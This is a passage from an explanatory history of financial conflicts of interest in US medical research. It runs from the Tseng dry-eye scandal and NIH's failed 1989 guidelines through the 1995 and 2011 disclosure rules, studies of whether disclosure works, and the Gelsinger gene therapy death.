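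The Boston Globe (1988) broke the story that October, alleging that Tseng had given the unapproved ointment to almost 300 patients and exaggerated its benefits while holding a large stake in Spectra. The Harvard Crimson's *Interesting Conflicts* (1988) put Tseng's stake at $3.4 million and Kenyon's at $340,000. According to the Crimson's *Eye Researcher Takes Leave* (1988), the Globe reported that Tseng and his family had made more than $1 million from the stock. Kenyon gave up his profits after a Medical School inquiry found a conflict of interest. Edward Maumenee, who had taught both men at Johns Hopkins University, was Spectra's chairman and chief stockholder.

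Daniel Tosteson, dean of Harvard Medical School, said the study had lacked sufficient safeguards against bias and that Kenyon had not supervised it sufficiently. In November Kenyon gave up his administrative posts at the infirmary. In February 1989 NIH also concluded that the infirmary had run the study improperly, and it wanted the infirmary to review the patients (*Hospital faulted for dry eye study*, *Science*, 1989).

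Multinational Monitor's *Corrupting Science* (1989) went further and stated as fact that Tseng had used fraudulent data to push up the share price. He was never found to have done so. The state medical board brought charges against both doctors in May 1990, and a magistrate, Joan Fink, considered them. Murray reported in *State Clears Prof Of Ethics Charges* that the board dismissed all the charges in March 1992.

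| Charge | What Fink found |
|---|---|
| Both doctors broke Harvard's policy by owning Spectra stock | The policy at the time did not forbid it |
| Tseng gave patients an experimental drug and changed the study plan without consulting hospital committees | He broke hospital policy, but never compromised patients' safety |
| Tseng publicly exaggerated the study's results | His remarks concerned earlier research at Johns Hopkins and did not misrepresent this study |
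| Kenyon failed to make Tseng follow the study plan, or to publicise the results promptly and accurately | No evidence suggested unethical or fraudulent conduct |

Fink also accepted that Tseng was sincerely trying to help a desperately ill patient when he gave the unapproved drug. The board still expressed "concerns" about both men. Murray mentions no ruling on the alleged stock manipulation, which a medical board would not normally handle. It is well established that both doctors owned stock in the company whose ointment they were testing and that Tseng broke hospital rules, but the claim that he falsified results to make money remains an allegation.

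Harvard's president, Derek Bok, said nobody had reported Tseng's financial interest as the guidelines required, so the university did not know about it. Bok's statement is compatible with Fink's ruling, because a policy can require doctors to report shares without forbidding them to own any. But Harvard relied on Tseng to report his own interest, and the supervisor best placed to notice it owned shares in the same company.

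In March 1990 the Medical School's Faculty Council approved a stricter policy. Doctors would need a committee's permission to hold stock in a company for which they were doing clinical research. By early 1992 the school was reviewing 16 doctors for possible conflicts.

Reason's *Ties That Bind* (2007) argues that the drug industry's critics cite the same handful of cases, Tseng's among them, because bad behaviour is rare among the thousands of trials each year. Fink's findings strengthen this argument by making one of the standard examples less damning. But a count of scandals includes only the holdings that somebody discovered. The Medical School had investigated Tseng earlier in 1988 and kept its inquiry secret, and the public learned about his shares from a newspaper.

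### The committee's 1990 report

Weiss's investigation led to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Are Scientific Misconduct and Conflicts of Interest Hazardous to Our Health?* (1990). One of its findings concerned payments rather than shares. John Voorhees co-wrote a paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in January 1988 on treating sun-damaged skin with Retin-A, a vitamin A drug. According to the Pink Sheet's *Retin-A Researcher Funding From Ortho Questioned by Rep. Weiss*, Voorhees received $253,120 in research grants from Ortho, the drug's maker, in the year before publication and $689,750 in the year after. Weiss took the figures from information Johnson & Johnson, Ortho's parent company, gave the subcommittee. He also alleged that Voorhees received 13 honoraria in 1988, including one for a press conference to announce the results.

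Weiss alleged only a potential conflict of interest, and the payments do not prove an actual one. The grants paid for research, and most of the money arrived after the paper, when Ortho had good reason to fund more work on a promising treatment. The honoraria are more troubling because a researcher can keep them. A rule that covered only shares would not have applied to any of this money. By the time the committee reported, NIH had proposed a rule that covered both shares and fees, but the proposal had failed.

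### What NIH proposed in September 1989

NIH already required the institutions it funded to have written policies on conflicts of interest, but Galasso called the existing guidelines toothless and said they did not even define "conflict of interest." He attributed the push for stronger guidelines to the t-PA paper. Multinational Monitor gave more credit to Weiss and the publicity about cases like Tseng's.

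In May 1989 Diane Zuckerman, who had led the staff work for Weiss's 1988 hearing, described a rule NIH was considering that would let scientists own any stock except in a company whose product they were studying for NIH. The Pink Sheet reported that she told a meeting the difficult part was defining a financial interest. NIH might count all stock, only large holdings, or only stock in companies with so few products that one study could move the price. It would also have to decide whether $1,000 or $30,000 in honoraria was too much.

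The proposal came out on 15 September in NIH's *Request for Comment on Proposed Guidelines for Policies on Conflict of Interest* (1989), which NIH issued jointly with its sister agency for alcohol, drug abuse and mental health research. It went well beyond Zuckerman's description:

- Investigators and others with an important role in a project could not own shares or options in a company that made a product under evaluation, or in any company that "would be affected by the outcome of the research". The same applied to their spouses and dependants.
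- People who made decisions about a project had to tell their institution about all their financial interests and outside professional work when they applied for money, and every year after that. The institution would normally keep the reports confidential.
- Researchers testing a company's product could not take fees, honoraria or a management job from that company. They could accept them from other companies if they disclosed them and the payments did not threaten their objectivity.
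- Researchers could not give a company with which they had a conflict any results that were not yet public.

NIH exempted blind trusts, diversified mutual funds, the makers of ordinary laboratory supplies, and research under a federal programme for small businesses. An institution could grant a waiver for a holding too small to influence the research, and NIH could allow a larger conflict if doing so served the public.

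The phrase about companies affected by the outcome caused much of the trouble. Suppose a biologist with Genentech shares had an NIH grant to study how yeast cells make proteins. The study would involve no patients and test no product, but a good result might help Genentech manufacture its drugs. Read literally, the proposal would have made the biologist sell the shares or give up the grant. It could have forced the same choice on Herbert Boyer and many other founders.

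Janet Newburgh, an NIH official, told Multinational Monitor that NIH meant only to stop researchers from holding stock in companies whose products they were testing. James Wyngaarden, who had left as NIH's director six weeks before publication, had also expected a rule for clinical trials. Mervis's *NIH Rebuffed, Rethinks New Ethics Regulations* quotes him as saying he was "astounded" by what he read. Even the broad version dealt with research that NIH paid for, so it apparently did not cover a shareholder who advised NIH on its safety rules.

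NIH called the terms of its ethics guidelines minimum standards, expected each applicant institution to certify that it had a matching policy, and warned that failure to comply could affect its funding. Few universities can have seen compliance as voluntary, though Multinational Monitor and Mervis's *NIH Ethics Guidelines Draw Hostile Response* both described it that way.

### Seven hundred letters

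NIH received more than 700 letters, most of them critical. Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT and several campuses of the University of California formally opposed the guidelines. MIT's vice president for research called them "flawed beyond redemption". Pfizer, Hoffmann-La Roche and dozens of small biotechnology companies objected too, and one executive predicted that the rules would hand biotechnology to the Japanese.

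The main argument for allowing shares was that they give professors a reason to do the tedious work of turning a discovery into a product. Congress had spent a decade encouraging them to do this work. Samuel Broder, director of the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, feared a new wall between public and private research after eight years of dismantling the old one. The Cancer Letter's *NCI FDA Make Progress On Some Issues, But Differences Remain On Endpoints* reports that he preferred disclosure to a ban on equity. John Mendelsohn, an outside adviser to the institute, said that "personal gain is part of life" and a risk worth taking to move medical research forward.

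Other critics predicted harm to patients. The Pink Sheet reported that a committee of NIH's AIDS trials network had warned that the programme might collapse if investigators withdrew and drug companies stopped taking part. Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute responsible for the network, called the guidelines a "potential disaster". Neither warning had been tested. Some AIDS researchers might plausibly have left, because the proposal also banned fees from the makers of the drugs they were testing, and a new disease had few experienced specialists.

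The Industrial Biotechnology Association wanted NIH to soften the guidelines into "voluntary points to consider" and to set a dollar threshold above which honoraria would count as a conflict. A threshold would have answered one of Zuckerman's questions, but voluntary points would have changed little for universities.

Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, withdrew the guidelines on 29 December 1989, two weeks after the deadline for comments. He said the government should not burden scientists in ways that might be unnecessary or counterproductive, and told NIH to prepare options for a formal regulation.

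Leonard Minsky, who led a group that wanted strict rules, believed that NIH had written the guidelines to fail. He thought NIH wanted to satisfy Weiss, provoke the universities and then use their anger as an excuse to retreat. An aide to Weiss said the theory was "not inconsistent" with NIH's conduct. NIH denied it, and its deputy director for outside research, Katherine Bick, said the agency was "not so Machiavellian". Careless drafting seems more likely, since Newburgh's narrow reading and Wyngaarden's surprise suggest that NIH published a broader ban than some of its officials wanted.

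NIH's next draft covered clinical studies of commercial products and, according to the Pink Sheet, left institutions to set and enforce the rules. Institutions would collect disclosures and eliminate "inappropriate" interests where necessary. No federal rule took effect until 1995.

### A ban that doctors wrote for themselves

Five months before NIH published its proposal, a group of heart researchers had announced a similar ban. Bernadine Healy of the Cleveland Clinic Foundation and her colleagues were running a trial, sponsored by NIH's heart institute, in patients who had undergone bypass surgery. Surgeons had used veins from the patients' legs to carry blood around blocked arteries, and the trial tested whether sharply lowering cholesterol and preventing clots would keep those veins from clogging. Merck, DuPont and Bristol-Myers made the drugs.

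The investigators could not buy, sell or hold stock or options in these companies while they were actively involved in the trial. They and their dependants also could not work for the companies as paid consultants. Each investigator had to file a yearly statement and report unpaid consulting, teaching and other research with the companies. Every participating centre agreed to the rules before the first patient enrolled, according to the Pink Sheet's *Conflict-of-Interest Guidelines Established in NHLBI Trial*. The group published the rules in April 1989, too early to know whether everyone would follow them.

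Healy's group wanted to protect the trial's credibility, which was also Galasso's concern about t-PA. The group suggested similar rules for the boards that monitor trials, because their members see confidential results. Arnold Relman, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, praised the rules but thought medicine needed "a broader and more institutionalized approach".

The ban was probably a small burden for the bypass investigators. They knew which three companies it covered and that it would end with their part in the trial. The companies were large and had many products, so one study was unlikely to make anyone rich. A doctor who did not want to sell could stay out of the trial and keep working elsewhere. Each investigator also benefited when the others followed the ban, because one colleague's shares could cast doubt on everyone's results.

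NIH was asking much more of the whole field. A professor who had founded a company might have had to give up either most of a fortune or the grants that supported the laboratory. A basic researcher could not always tell which companies a discovery would affect, and the restriction might last as long as NIH kept renewing the grants. Young companies also had more to lose than Merck, since they often depended on the scientists who owned part of them.

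A narrower rule for clinical trials would have avoided many of these problems, and other groups accepted one. Public Citizen, a consumer group, cites a 16-site trial of a Merck drug in which investigators and their immediate families could not own Merck stock. Even a rule like that can exclude a valuable expert. Richard Rose, a vice president of the San Diego company Cytel, told BioWorld in 1994 that Cytel had run a melanoma trial without one of the best outside researchers because he was a Cytel director and consultant. Rose thought this was the right decision, partly to protect Cytel's share price, since stock analysts look for flaws in published research.

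## The federal disclosure rule and whether disclosure works

NIH's failed 1989 proposal would have forced many scientists to sell shares. The rule that eventually followed, the Public Health Service's *Objectivity in Research* (1995), left that decision to their universities. It took effect on 1 October 1995 and covered research funded by the Public Health Service, the group of federal health agencies that includes NIH. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's other academic science, adopted an almost identical policy the same day.

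The draft had drawn 102 comments, compared with more than 700 letters in 1989. Most of the comments supported giving universities the main responsibility. The response was probably calmer because the new rule did not ban holding any shares.

### How the 1995 rule worked

1. Everyone "responsible for the design, conduct, or reporting" of the research went through their financial interests, including those of a spouse and dependent children. Shares, options, fees, patents and royalties all counted. A student or technician could fall under the rule, although MIT News reported that MIT would not normally ask students or postdoctoral researchers to report.
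2. They could leave out small interests. A shareholding was small only if it was worth no more than $10,000 and also made up no more than 5 per cent of the company. In an example from NSF's *Investigator Financial Disclosure Policy* (1995), a $20,000 stake still counted even though it was only 1 per cent of the company. Fees were small if the researcher expected no more than $10,000 over the next year.
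3. They reported the remaining interests only if the research seemed reasonably likely to affect them, or to affect the company concerned. The report went to an official at their own university by the time the university applied for the grant.
4. The official decided whether an interest could "directly and significantly affect" the research. If it could, there was a conflict of interest.
5. The university had to "manage, reduce, or eliminate" the conflict before it spent any of the grant.

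The last step gave universities a lot of freedom. They could publish the interest, have independent reviewers monitor the research, change the research plan, take the scientist off the project or make the scientist sell. The rule did not specify which of these suited which conflict, so a university could comply by publishing a large shareholding and doing nothing else. Krimsky complained that universities had no incentive to prohibit conflicts and no standards to meet. NSF even let a university impose no conditions if they would be ineffective or unfair and the benefits to science or public health outweighed the possible harm.

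The government learned very little about the conflicts. Before spending the money, a university had to tell the Public Health Service that a conflict existed and had been dealt with, but not what it was. NSF required universities to report only the conflicts they could not manage, and it exempted institutions with 50 or fewer employees.

The public learned even less. NSF and NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), said in *Frequently Asked Questions Concerning the Department of Health and Human Services Objectivity* (1996) that researchers' financial records would not be public. The agencies would not normally hold the records, and if they did, they would resist requests for them under the Freedom of Information Act. California's filings had been open to anyone since 1982. Federal officials raised the threshold from $5,000 to $10,000 partly because commenters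 said California's universities had found no problems with interests below $10,000.

To estimate the paperwork, the Public Health Service assumed that 35,000 investigators would go through the process each year, that 20,000 files would be needed and that universities would report at most 200 conflicts, or one for every 100 files. It also allowed for up to five cases a year in which a researcher broke a university's policy and biased the research as a result, and called this a generous estimate. These were guesses, but they show that the officials expected the rule to affect few people.

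The rule did not cover advice to government. A biologist who advised NIH on safety had to report shares only if a federal grant for the biologist's own research might affect them. The rule also did not cover shares that a university owned, such as the stake Harvard had considered taking in 1980.

### A founder with unlisted shares

In a hypothetical case, a biologist founds a company in 1996 and keeps 4 per cent of it. The shares do not trade on any exchange, but a fair estimate of the company's value is $200,000, which makes the stake worth $8,000. The biologist then applies for an NIH grant to study how yeast cells make proteins, a process the company hopes to use. The stake is below both limits, so the biologist does not have to report it.

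A year later an investor buys out another founder at a price that values the company at $10 million, making the biologist's 4 per cent worth $400,000. The rule treats a holding that grows past the limit like a new one, so the biologist must report it straight away or at the next annual update, depending on the university's policy. But this duty applies only if the biologist accepts that the yeast research might affect the company.

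If the biologist reports the stake, the university official might ask a colleague to check the data and require a statement in any published paper. The university then tells NIH that it has found a conflict and managed it, but NIH does not learn the company's name or that $400,000 is involved. Readers of the paper might learn about the shares, but only if the official chose to require a statement.

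The 5 per cent test could catch founders whose shares were still worth little. A biologist with 10 per cent of a company worth $50,000 would have had to report a stake of only $5,000. The test missed the founder in the first example, who had kept too small a percentage. Some commenters had asked for a separate threshold for unlisted shares, but the Public Health Service refused because a second threshold would complicate the definition.

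### What the inspectors found

In 2001 the General Accounting Office examined five of the universities that received the most NIH money. According to NIH's *Conflict of Interest Workshop Summary* (2002), Janet Heinrich, who presented the results, said that the universities' policies varied greatly and that all five let researchers certify their own compliance. The universities kept information about conflicts in several places and formats and were confused about what to report to the Public Health Service.

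In a 2008 report, the HHS inspector general examined how the government handled conflicts of interest in NIH-funded research. NIH could not give an accurate count of the conflicts universities had reported between 2004 and 2006, and most of the reports it did have included no details about the conflict. NIH had less excuse for lacking an accurate count than for lacking the details, which the rule did not require universities to provide.

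A second report, *How Grantees Manage Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2009), covered 41 NIH-funded institutions that had reported conflicts. Shares were the most common kind of conflict. Ninety per cent of the institutions relied entirely on researchers to decide which interests were relevant to their work. Nearly half did not ask for exact amounts, so their officials might not have known whether a scientist's stake was worth $15,000 or $15 million.

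The inspectors were checking procedures, so they could not say how often shares had biased the research. When some commenters later pointed out that there was little evidence of such bias, the department agreed that research on the question was limited, but said the 1995 rule had always aimed to prevent bias instead of waiting for proof.

### The 2011 revision

By 2011, newspapers had reported several allegations of bias among federally funded researchers, and Congress had told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to strengthen its disclosure rule. HHS's *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011) gave universities until August 2012 to comply.

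| | 1995 rule | 2011 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Listed shares a researcher must consider reporting | Worth over $10,000, or over 5% of the company | Worth over $5,000 |
| Unlisted shares | Same limits as listed shares | Any amount |
| Who decides whether the shares are relevant to the research | The researcher | The university |
| What the funding agency learns | That a conflict exists | The company, the type of interest, its approximate value and the main parts of the university's plan |
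| What the public can learn | Nothing from the agency | Conflicts among a project's senior staff |

The founder with 4 per cent of a $200,000 company would now have to report the shares from the start. According to UNE's *Major Changes to the 1995 Regulations*, a university's guide to the new rule, researchers must report every interest related to their "institutional responsibilities", which can include teaching and clinical work as well as research. The founder could no longer leave the shares unreported by deciding that yeast proteins were unrelated to the company.

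The rule gives the public limited access to this information. HHS had proposed that every university post its researchers' conflicts on a website. After complaints about privacy and cost, it let universities instead answer any request in writing within five business days. At universities that do this, an outsider has to know which scientist to ask about. The university discloses an interest only if it has judged it to be a conflict, and for unlisted shares it may simply say that the value cannot be readily determined.

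HHS also required universities that discovered a conflict late to check within 120 days whether the research had been biased in the meantime. Many commenters doubted that anyone could determine this. According to a footnote in the Federal Register (2011), cases of noncompliance had increased in recent years but were still well below the government's estimate. The low number could mean that researchers were mostly honest or that universities rarely checked.

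Universities have since pressed for lighter rules. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) set out 53 options for reducing researchers' paperwork. A presentation by COGR, an association of research institutions, lists two that concern conflicts of interest. One would have every federal agency copy NSF's policy. The other would return the Public Health Service's threshold to $10,000 and adjust it for inflation. Prices have roughly doubled since 1995, so a $10,000 threshold today would be stricter than the original. Copying NSF's policy could be the bigger change if universities stopped reporting to agencies the conflicts they thought they had under control.

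Neither option appears to have become a rule by late 2026. HHS (2026) reports that NIH has adopted standard government-wide forms on which scientists list their outside research support, but a founder's shares are not research support. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) reports that NSF is rewriting its entire grant guide, and NSF has since asked for a second round of comments.

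### What journals printed

Journals could reach the doctors and scientists who relied on the research, which the federal rule did not. After the *New England Journal of Medicine* began requiring disclosure in 1984, other medical journals followed. Some, including the *New England Journal*, also barred authors with conflicts from writing reviews and commentaries, which leave more room for opinion than reports of experiments. In 2002 the *New England Journal* narrowed its ban to significant interests because its editors were struggling to find authors who qualified.

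Few papers carried a disclosure. Krimsky and Rothenberg's 2001 study found that only about 16 per cent of nearly 1,400 leading journals had a conflict-of-interest policy in 1997. In 181 journals that had one, 327 of the 61,134 original research articles published that year, or about 0.5 per cent, disclosed an author's personal financial interest.

It is hard to believe that so few authors had interests. Krimsky's earlier study had found financial ties for 34 per cent of articles by lead authors in Massachusetts. Massachusetts was unusual and his definition of a tie was broad, but even a tenth of that rate would have produced about 2,000 disclosures. Some authors probably did not think their interests were relevant, some may have ignored the policy, and some editors may have collected statements without printing them.

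Researchers can now check authors' disclosures against the payment records that American drug companies must publish. Wayant and colleagues (2018) did this for 344 cancer doctors who had written up drug trials, and found that about a third had not fully disclosed payments from the trial's sponsor. Disclosure had become much more common since 1997 but was still unreliable. The records are less help with biologists who are not doctors, because companies do not have to report payments to them.

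### Does telling people about a conflict improve the advice?

Even perfect compliance would not help much if disclosure made the advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) with about 150 students. Some, the estimators, guessed the value of the coins in a series of jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance. The others, the advisers, could examine each jar closely before suggesting a figure.

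Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed high, so they had a conflict of interest. The researchers told only some of the estimators about the conflict.

| Adviser's situation | Average advice | Average guess after hearing it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | $16.50 | $14.20 | $2.30 |
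| Conflict, not disclosed | $20.20 | $16.80 | $3.40 |
| Conflict, disclosed | $24.20 | $18.10 | $6.10 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical. They set their guesses about $2.70 further below the advice than estimators who did not know about the conflict. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the guesses were still about $1.30 higher. Estimators earned less when the conflict was disclosed, and advisers earned more.

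The researchers suggested that some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the estimators to discount what they said, and that others may have felt that a warning had made exaggeration fair. The same team found a similar pattern in 2011, using house prices instead of coins. But Ismayilov and Potters did not find this effect in a different advice game, which they described in their 2013 paper *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*.

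In all these experiments, the advisers could not avoid their conflicts. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein changed that in some of the conditions they tested in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), which reports three experiments with real money. When advisers could not avoid a conflict, disclosure again failed to improve their advice. When they could choose whether to accept one, the prospect of disclosure led more of them to turn it down, and their advice became less biased. They seemed to dislike being seen as biased.

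Stanley Cohen had done much the same in the 1970s, when he turned down a founder's share of Genentech partly to protect his credibility in the debate over regulation. But the students were giving up a few dollars. Boyer would have been giving up tens of millions, and he would have had to sell shares he already owned rather than decline an offer. Disclosure is therefore more likely to deter a scientist from joining another advisory board than to make a founder sell.

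### From jars of coins to scientific advice

Scientists would probably exaggerate less freely than the students did. The students were strangers playing for small sums, and nobody would remember their advice the next day. A scientist who misleads NIH risks a reputation built over decades. The payoff is also less direct, since one adviser's opinion may have no effect on a share price. However, someone could check the students' advice by counting the coins, while advice about a new hazard may go unchecked for years. A scientist can also lean towards the answer that benefits them without saying anything false.

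In the experiments, the estimators heard about the conflict before they used the advice. Under the 1995 federal rule, a scientist told a university official about the shares. The people who relied on the research might never find out, in which case they could not discount for the conflict. The scientist might still feel that reporting the shares had settled the matter, though nobody seems to have tested this.

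Experiments on how professionals react to disclosure have had mixed results. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent about 270 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, some well designed and some poor. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when NIH had, and doctors marked down even well-designed trials if a company had funded them. This supports George Galasso's worry that a doctor in Iowa would ignore a sound study because its authors owned shares.

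John and colleagues (2019) found the opposite problem at a medical journal. They randomly chose some of its reviewers to see the authors' conflict-of-interest statements before judging the papers. More than 800 reviewers took part over several years, and the statements made no detectable difference to their ratings. The reviewers may have trusted their own reading of the evidence, or may not have known what to do with the information. Government officials who hear that an adviser owns shares could easily have the same difficulty.

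In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. Committee members may therefore find it easier to reject a shareholder's advice after the shareholder has left the room.

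## A gene therapy death and a ban on shares at NIH, 1999 to 2005

On 13 September 1999, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) infused a genetically altered virus into the liver of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona. He died four days later. It was the first death that doctors attributed directly to gene therapy, which uses recombinant DNA to change the genes in a patient's cells. James Wilson directed Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy and, as the trial's sponsor, answered to regulators for it. He also owned nearly a third of a company that stood to gain if the trial succeeded. Penn knew about the shares, had set conditions on them and had mentioned his financial interest in the consent form.

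### The agreement over Genovo

Wilson helped found the company, Genovo, in 1992 while at the University of Michigan. Penn recruited him the following year. Genovo had the rights to market his gene therapy discoveries, and by 1999 it was paying his institute more than $4 million a year, according to Steinbrook, in *The Gelsinger Case*. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Traber out, U. seeking successor* (2000) put Genovo's contribution at 20 per cent of the institute's funding. Wilson and his immediate family held 30 per cent of the company, and Penn held 3.2 per cent.

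In December 1994 Penn's technology transfer office asked the medical centre's conflict-of-interest committee to review the arrangement. Members asked how Wilson could stay impartial when his decisions might affect Genovo or its investor Biogen, which Walter Gilbert had co-founded. The draft minutes of a February 1995 meeting, but not the final ones, also recorded a question about how Wilson and Penn could avoid liability "if a patient died".

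The committee had the figures it needed to estimate the value of James Wilson's stake. Robin Fretwell Wilson's *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* (2010) used internal Penn documents she obtained from Gelsinger's father and his lawyer. These gave the terms on which Biogen had bought its shares, which implied that James Wilson's stake was worth between $28.5 million and $33 million, about 3,000 times the $10,000 threshold in the 1995 federal disclosure rule.

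Penn let Wilson keep the shares on several conditions:

- His shares carried no votes and had to stay below 30 per cent of the company.
- He could not work for Genovo or sit on its scientific advisory board.
- He gave up the royalties that Penn would normally have paid him on Genovo's products.
- Two committees oversaw his relationship with the company.
- Patients in the institute's trials received a written statement about the financial interest.

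These terms were strict for the time. But apart from the lost royalties, they mostly dealt with Wilson's control over Genovo and not with what he could gain from it, which was also the weakness of Yale's 1982 test.

### What the patients knew

The trial tested a gene therapy for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a rare inherited disease in which the liver cannot clear ammonia from the blood. Wilson's team altered an adenovirus so that it could not multiply and would carry a working copy of the missing gene into liver cells. The team wanted to find a safe dose, so none of the 18 patients could expect to benefit. Gelsinger had a mild form of the disease, which diet and drugs generally controlled. He told his father that at worst he would die and perhaps help doctors save sick babies.

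The consent form stated on page 11, just above the space for the signature, that Penn, Wilson and Genovo had "a financial interest in a successful outcome". The sentence gave no amounts. Steinbrook calls such a statement highly unusual for its time.

Wilson seems to have been less open in conversation. According to *Mistakes Were Made (by Geneticist James Wilson)*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group critical of him, he told Gelsinger's father, Paul, that he was an "unpaid consultant" to Genovo. This may have been literally true, since Penn had barred him from holding a job at the company, but it left out his shares. Two Washington Post reporters recalled that Wilson had twice told one of them that his company had no interest in the experiment. He later blamed a miscommunication.

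In 1995 Penn's review board approved a version of the form that disclosed the deaths of monkeys given high doses of a similar virus. Robin Fretwell Wilson found that the version Gelsinger received left this out. That information probably mattered more to a patient than the size of James Wilson's stake.

### Did the shares contribute to the safety failures?

Federal investigators found that Gelsinger should not have received the infusion, because his liver was not working well enough that day to meet the trial's entry limit. They also found that some earlier patients had suffered liver reactions severe enough to require a pause in the study, but the researchers neither paused it nor told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) immediately. The researchers were also slow to report new tests in which some monkeys died at about 15 times Gelsinger's dose, although monkeys that received a dose like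 his had only minor liver problems.

In January 2000 the FDA stopped all of the institute's clinical trials. That November it began proceedings to disqualify Wilson from testing experimental drugs on patients. The six violations it cited concerned matters such as the trial plan, safety reports, consent and record-keeping, not his shares.

No inquiry established that the shares caused any of these failures. Steinbrook writes that no evidence links Wilson's or Penn's financial interests to the death. An outside panel appointed by Penn's president concluded in April 2000 that holding equity in clinical trials may be unwise "even if, in reality, there is no practical effect whatsoever".

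Enrolling Gelsinger, carrying on after the liver reactions and leaving out the monkeys' deaths all helped to keep the trial going. That was in a shareholder's interest, which might make an observer suspicious, but it was also in the interest of any scientist who hoped to be first with a new treatment. Wilson has also pointed to the staff's workload as an explanation for the failures. Each research nurse was looking after up to three gene therapy trials, and a quality assurance group of at most seven people covered up to seven trials as well as laboratory and manufacturing work.

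Poor reporting was common elsewhere. Woo (2000), who had just finished a term as president of the American Society of Gene Therapy, wrote that gene therapy researchers had told NIH about only 6 per cent of the serious adverse events they were supposed to report from their trials. Woo thought many had stopped reporting to NIH because they misunderstood a change in the RAC's role. Such widespread under-reporting makes Wilson's shares a less convincing explanation for his team's lapses. Money could still have been a cause, because many of the other researchers had company ties too.

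### The sale of Genovo and the settlement

In August 2000, less than a year after Gelsinger's death, Targeted Genetics of Seattle agreed to buy Genovo with its own shares. Wilson was to receive shares then worth about $13.5 million, and Penn was to receive shares worth about $1.4 million. Wilson said he had no role in the decision to merge. Targeted Genetics' share price later collapsed, and he maintains that he made much less than the reported figure.

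Gelsinger's family sued Wilson, Penn and others that September and settled two months later on undisclosed terms. The federal government brought its own case under a law against false claims for public money. It alleged that the researchers and their institutions had made false statements to NIH, the FDA and the review boards, and had failed to obtain proper consent. The Justice Department's announcement of the federal settlement, reproduced in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac as *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005), does not list the shares among the allegations.

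Nobody admitted wrongdoing, but Penn paid $517,496, a little over a third of the value of its Genovo stake at the time of the sale. Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where one of Wilson's collaborators worked, paid $514,622. Wilson could not sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years, and had to complete training and work under supervision before returning to unrestricted research on patients.

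The settlement also required Wilson to write an article about what he had learned. In *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (Wilson, 2009), he recalled that he had at first thought the accusation of a financial conflict was unfounded. The team had planned the trial before Genovo had much money, Genovo did not sponsor or directly pay for it, and the disease was too rare to interest investors. But Genovo was a major funder of his laboratory, which had developed the virus.

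Wilson had since changed his mind. A successful trial could have raised the value of Genovo and other gene therapy companies by showing that the method worked. He wrote that he could not convincingly prove that the shares had not affected him, or separate the desire for money from a scientist's ordinary wish for recognition. He considered Penn's conditions "inadequate" to settle doubts about his conduct, and thought disclosure was not enough.

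In the article that the settlement required him to write, Wilson recommended that people with a financial conflict stay out of running a trial but continue to help with laboratory work, trial design and the interpretation of results, because they might know more about the science than anyone else. This would keep shareholders from making decisions about patients' care during a trial, but design and interpretation also leave a lot of room for judgment. Wilson had an obvious interest in how the article portrayed him, but he conceded more in it than the settlement required.

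### The gene therapists' ban

In May 2000 the American Society of Gene Therapy published a new policy, although there was no proof that Wilson's shares had done harm. Under the policy, researchers directly responsible for selecting patients, obtaining their consent or managing their treatment must not hold "equity, stock options or comparable arrangements" in a company sponsoring the trial. For *New Guidelines for Gene Therapy*, Kaledin spoke to Ronald Crystal of Weill Cornell Medical Center, who had founded the company GenVec and still owned about 2 per cent of it. Crystal said the policy would affect him directly. He denied ever hiding a bad reaction to protect the company, and said that most gene therapists had some tie to industry because they had to get resources from somewhere.

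Woo presented the policy that August at a government meeting, recorded in HHS's *Conference on Human Subject Protection and Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2000). He said the society, which had more than 2,500 members, had received no complaints about the ban. That suggests less resistance than NIH met in 1989, but the society only asked its members to comply, and Woo mentioned no penalty for those who did not.

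The ban might not have applied to the case that prompted it. Penn said that Wilson did not recruit or treat patients or obtain their consent. The FDA took a broader view of his role and pointed out that he had attended meetings where the team discussed prospective patients. But even if he was responsible for selecting patients, a literal reading of the ban would have let him keep his shares in Genovo, because it covered only companies that sponsored the trial, and the sponsor was Wilson himself.

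Penn's own policy of April 2003 would have come closer. It generally barred doctors running a trial from holding any unlisted shares in the sponsor, or more than $10,000 of listed shares, until a year after the trial ended. It also barred them from owning rights to the product they were testing, a ban that could have covered Wilson's patents on adenoviruses. A committee could make an exception in "compelling circumstances".

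David Korn, who spoke for medical schools at the August 2000 meeting, thought that disclosure alone might no longer be enough and that some financial interests should be unacceptable. The federal government did not make his view a rule. In 2004 HHS issued nonbinding guidance advising universities and review boards to consider whether financial interests might harm patients.

### NIH's own scientists

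In 1995, the year universities came under the federal disclosure rule, NIH loosened its limits on outside consulting by its own staff. It employed thousands of scientists, some running laboratories on its campus and others managing its grants to universities. Press reports in 2003 and congressional hearings in 2004 revealed that some of these scientists had taken payments from companies without reporting them. NIH had faced disputes over its officials' finances before, including the one that preceded James Watson's resignation from its genome project, but the new revelations led to much broader restrictions.

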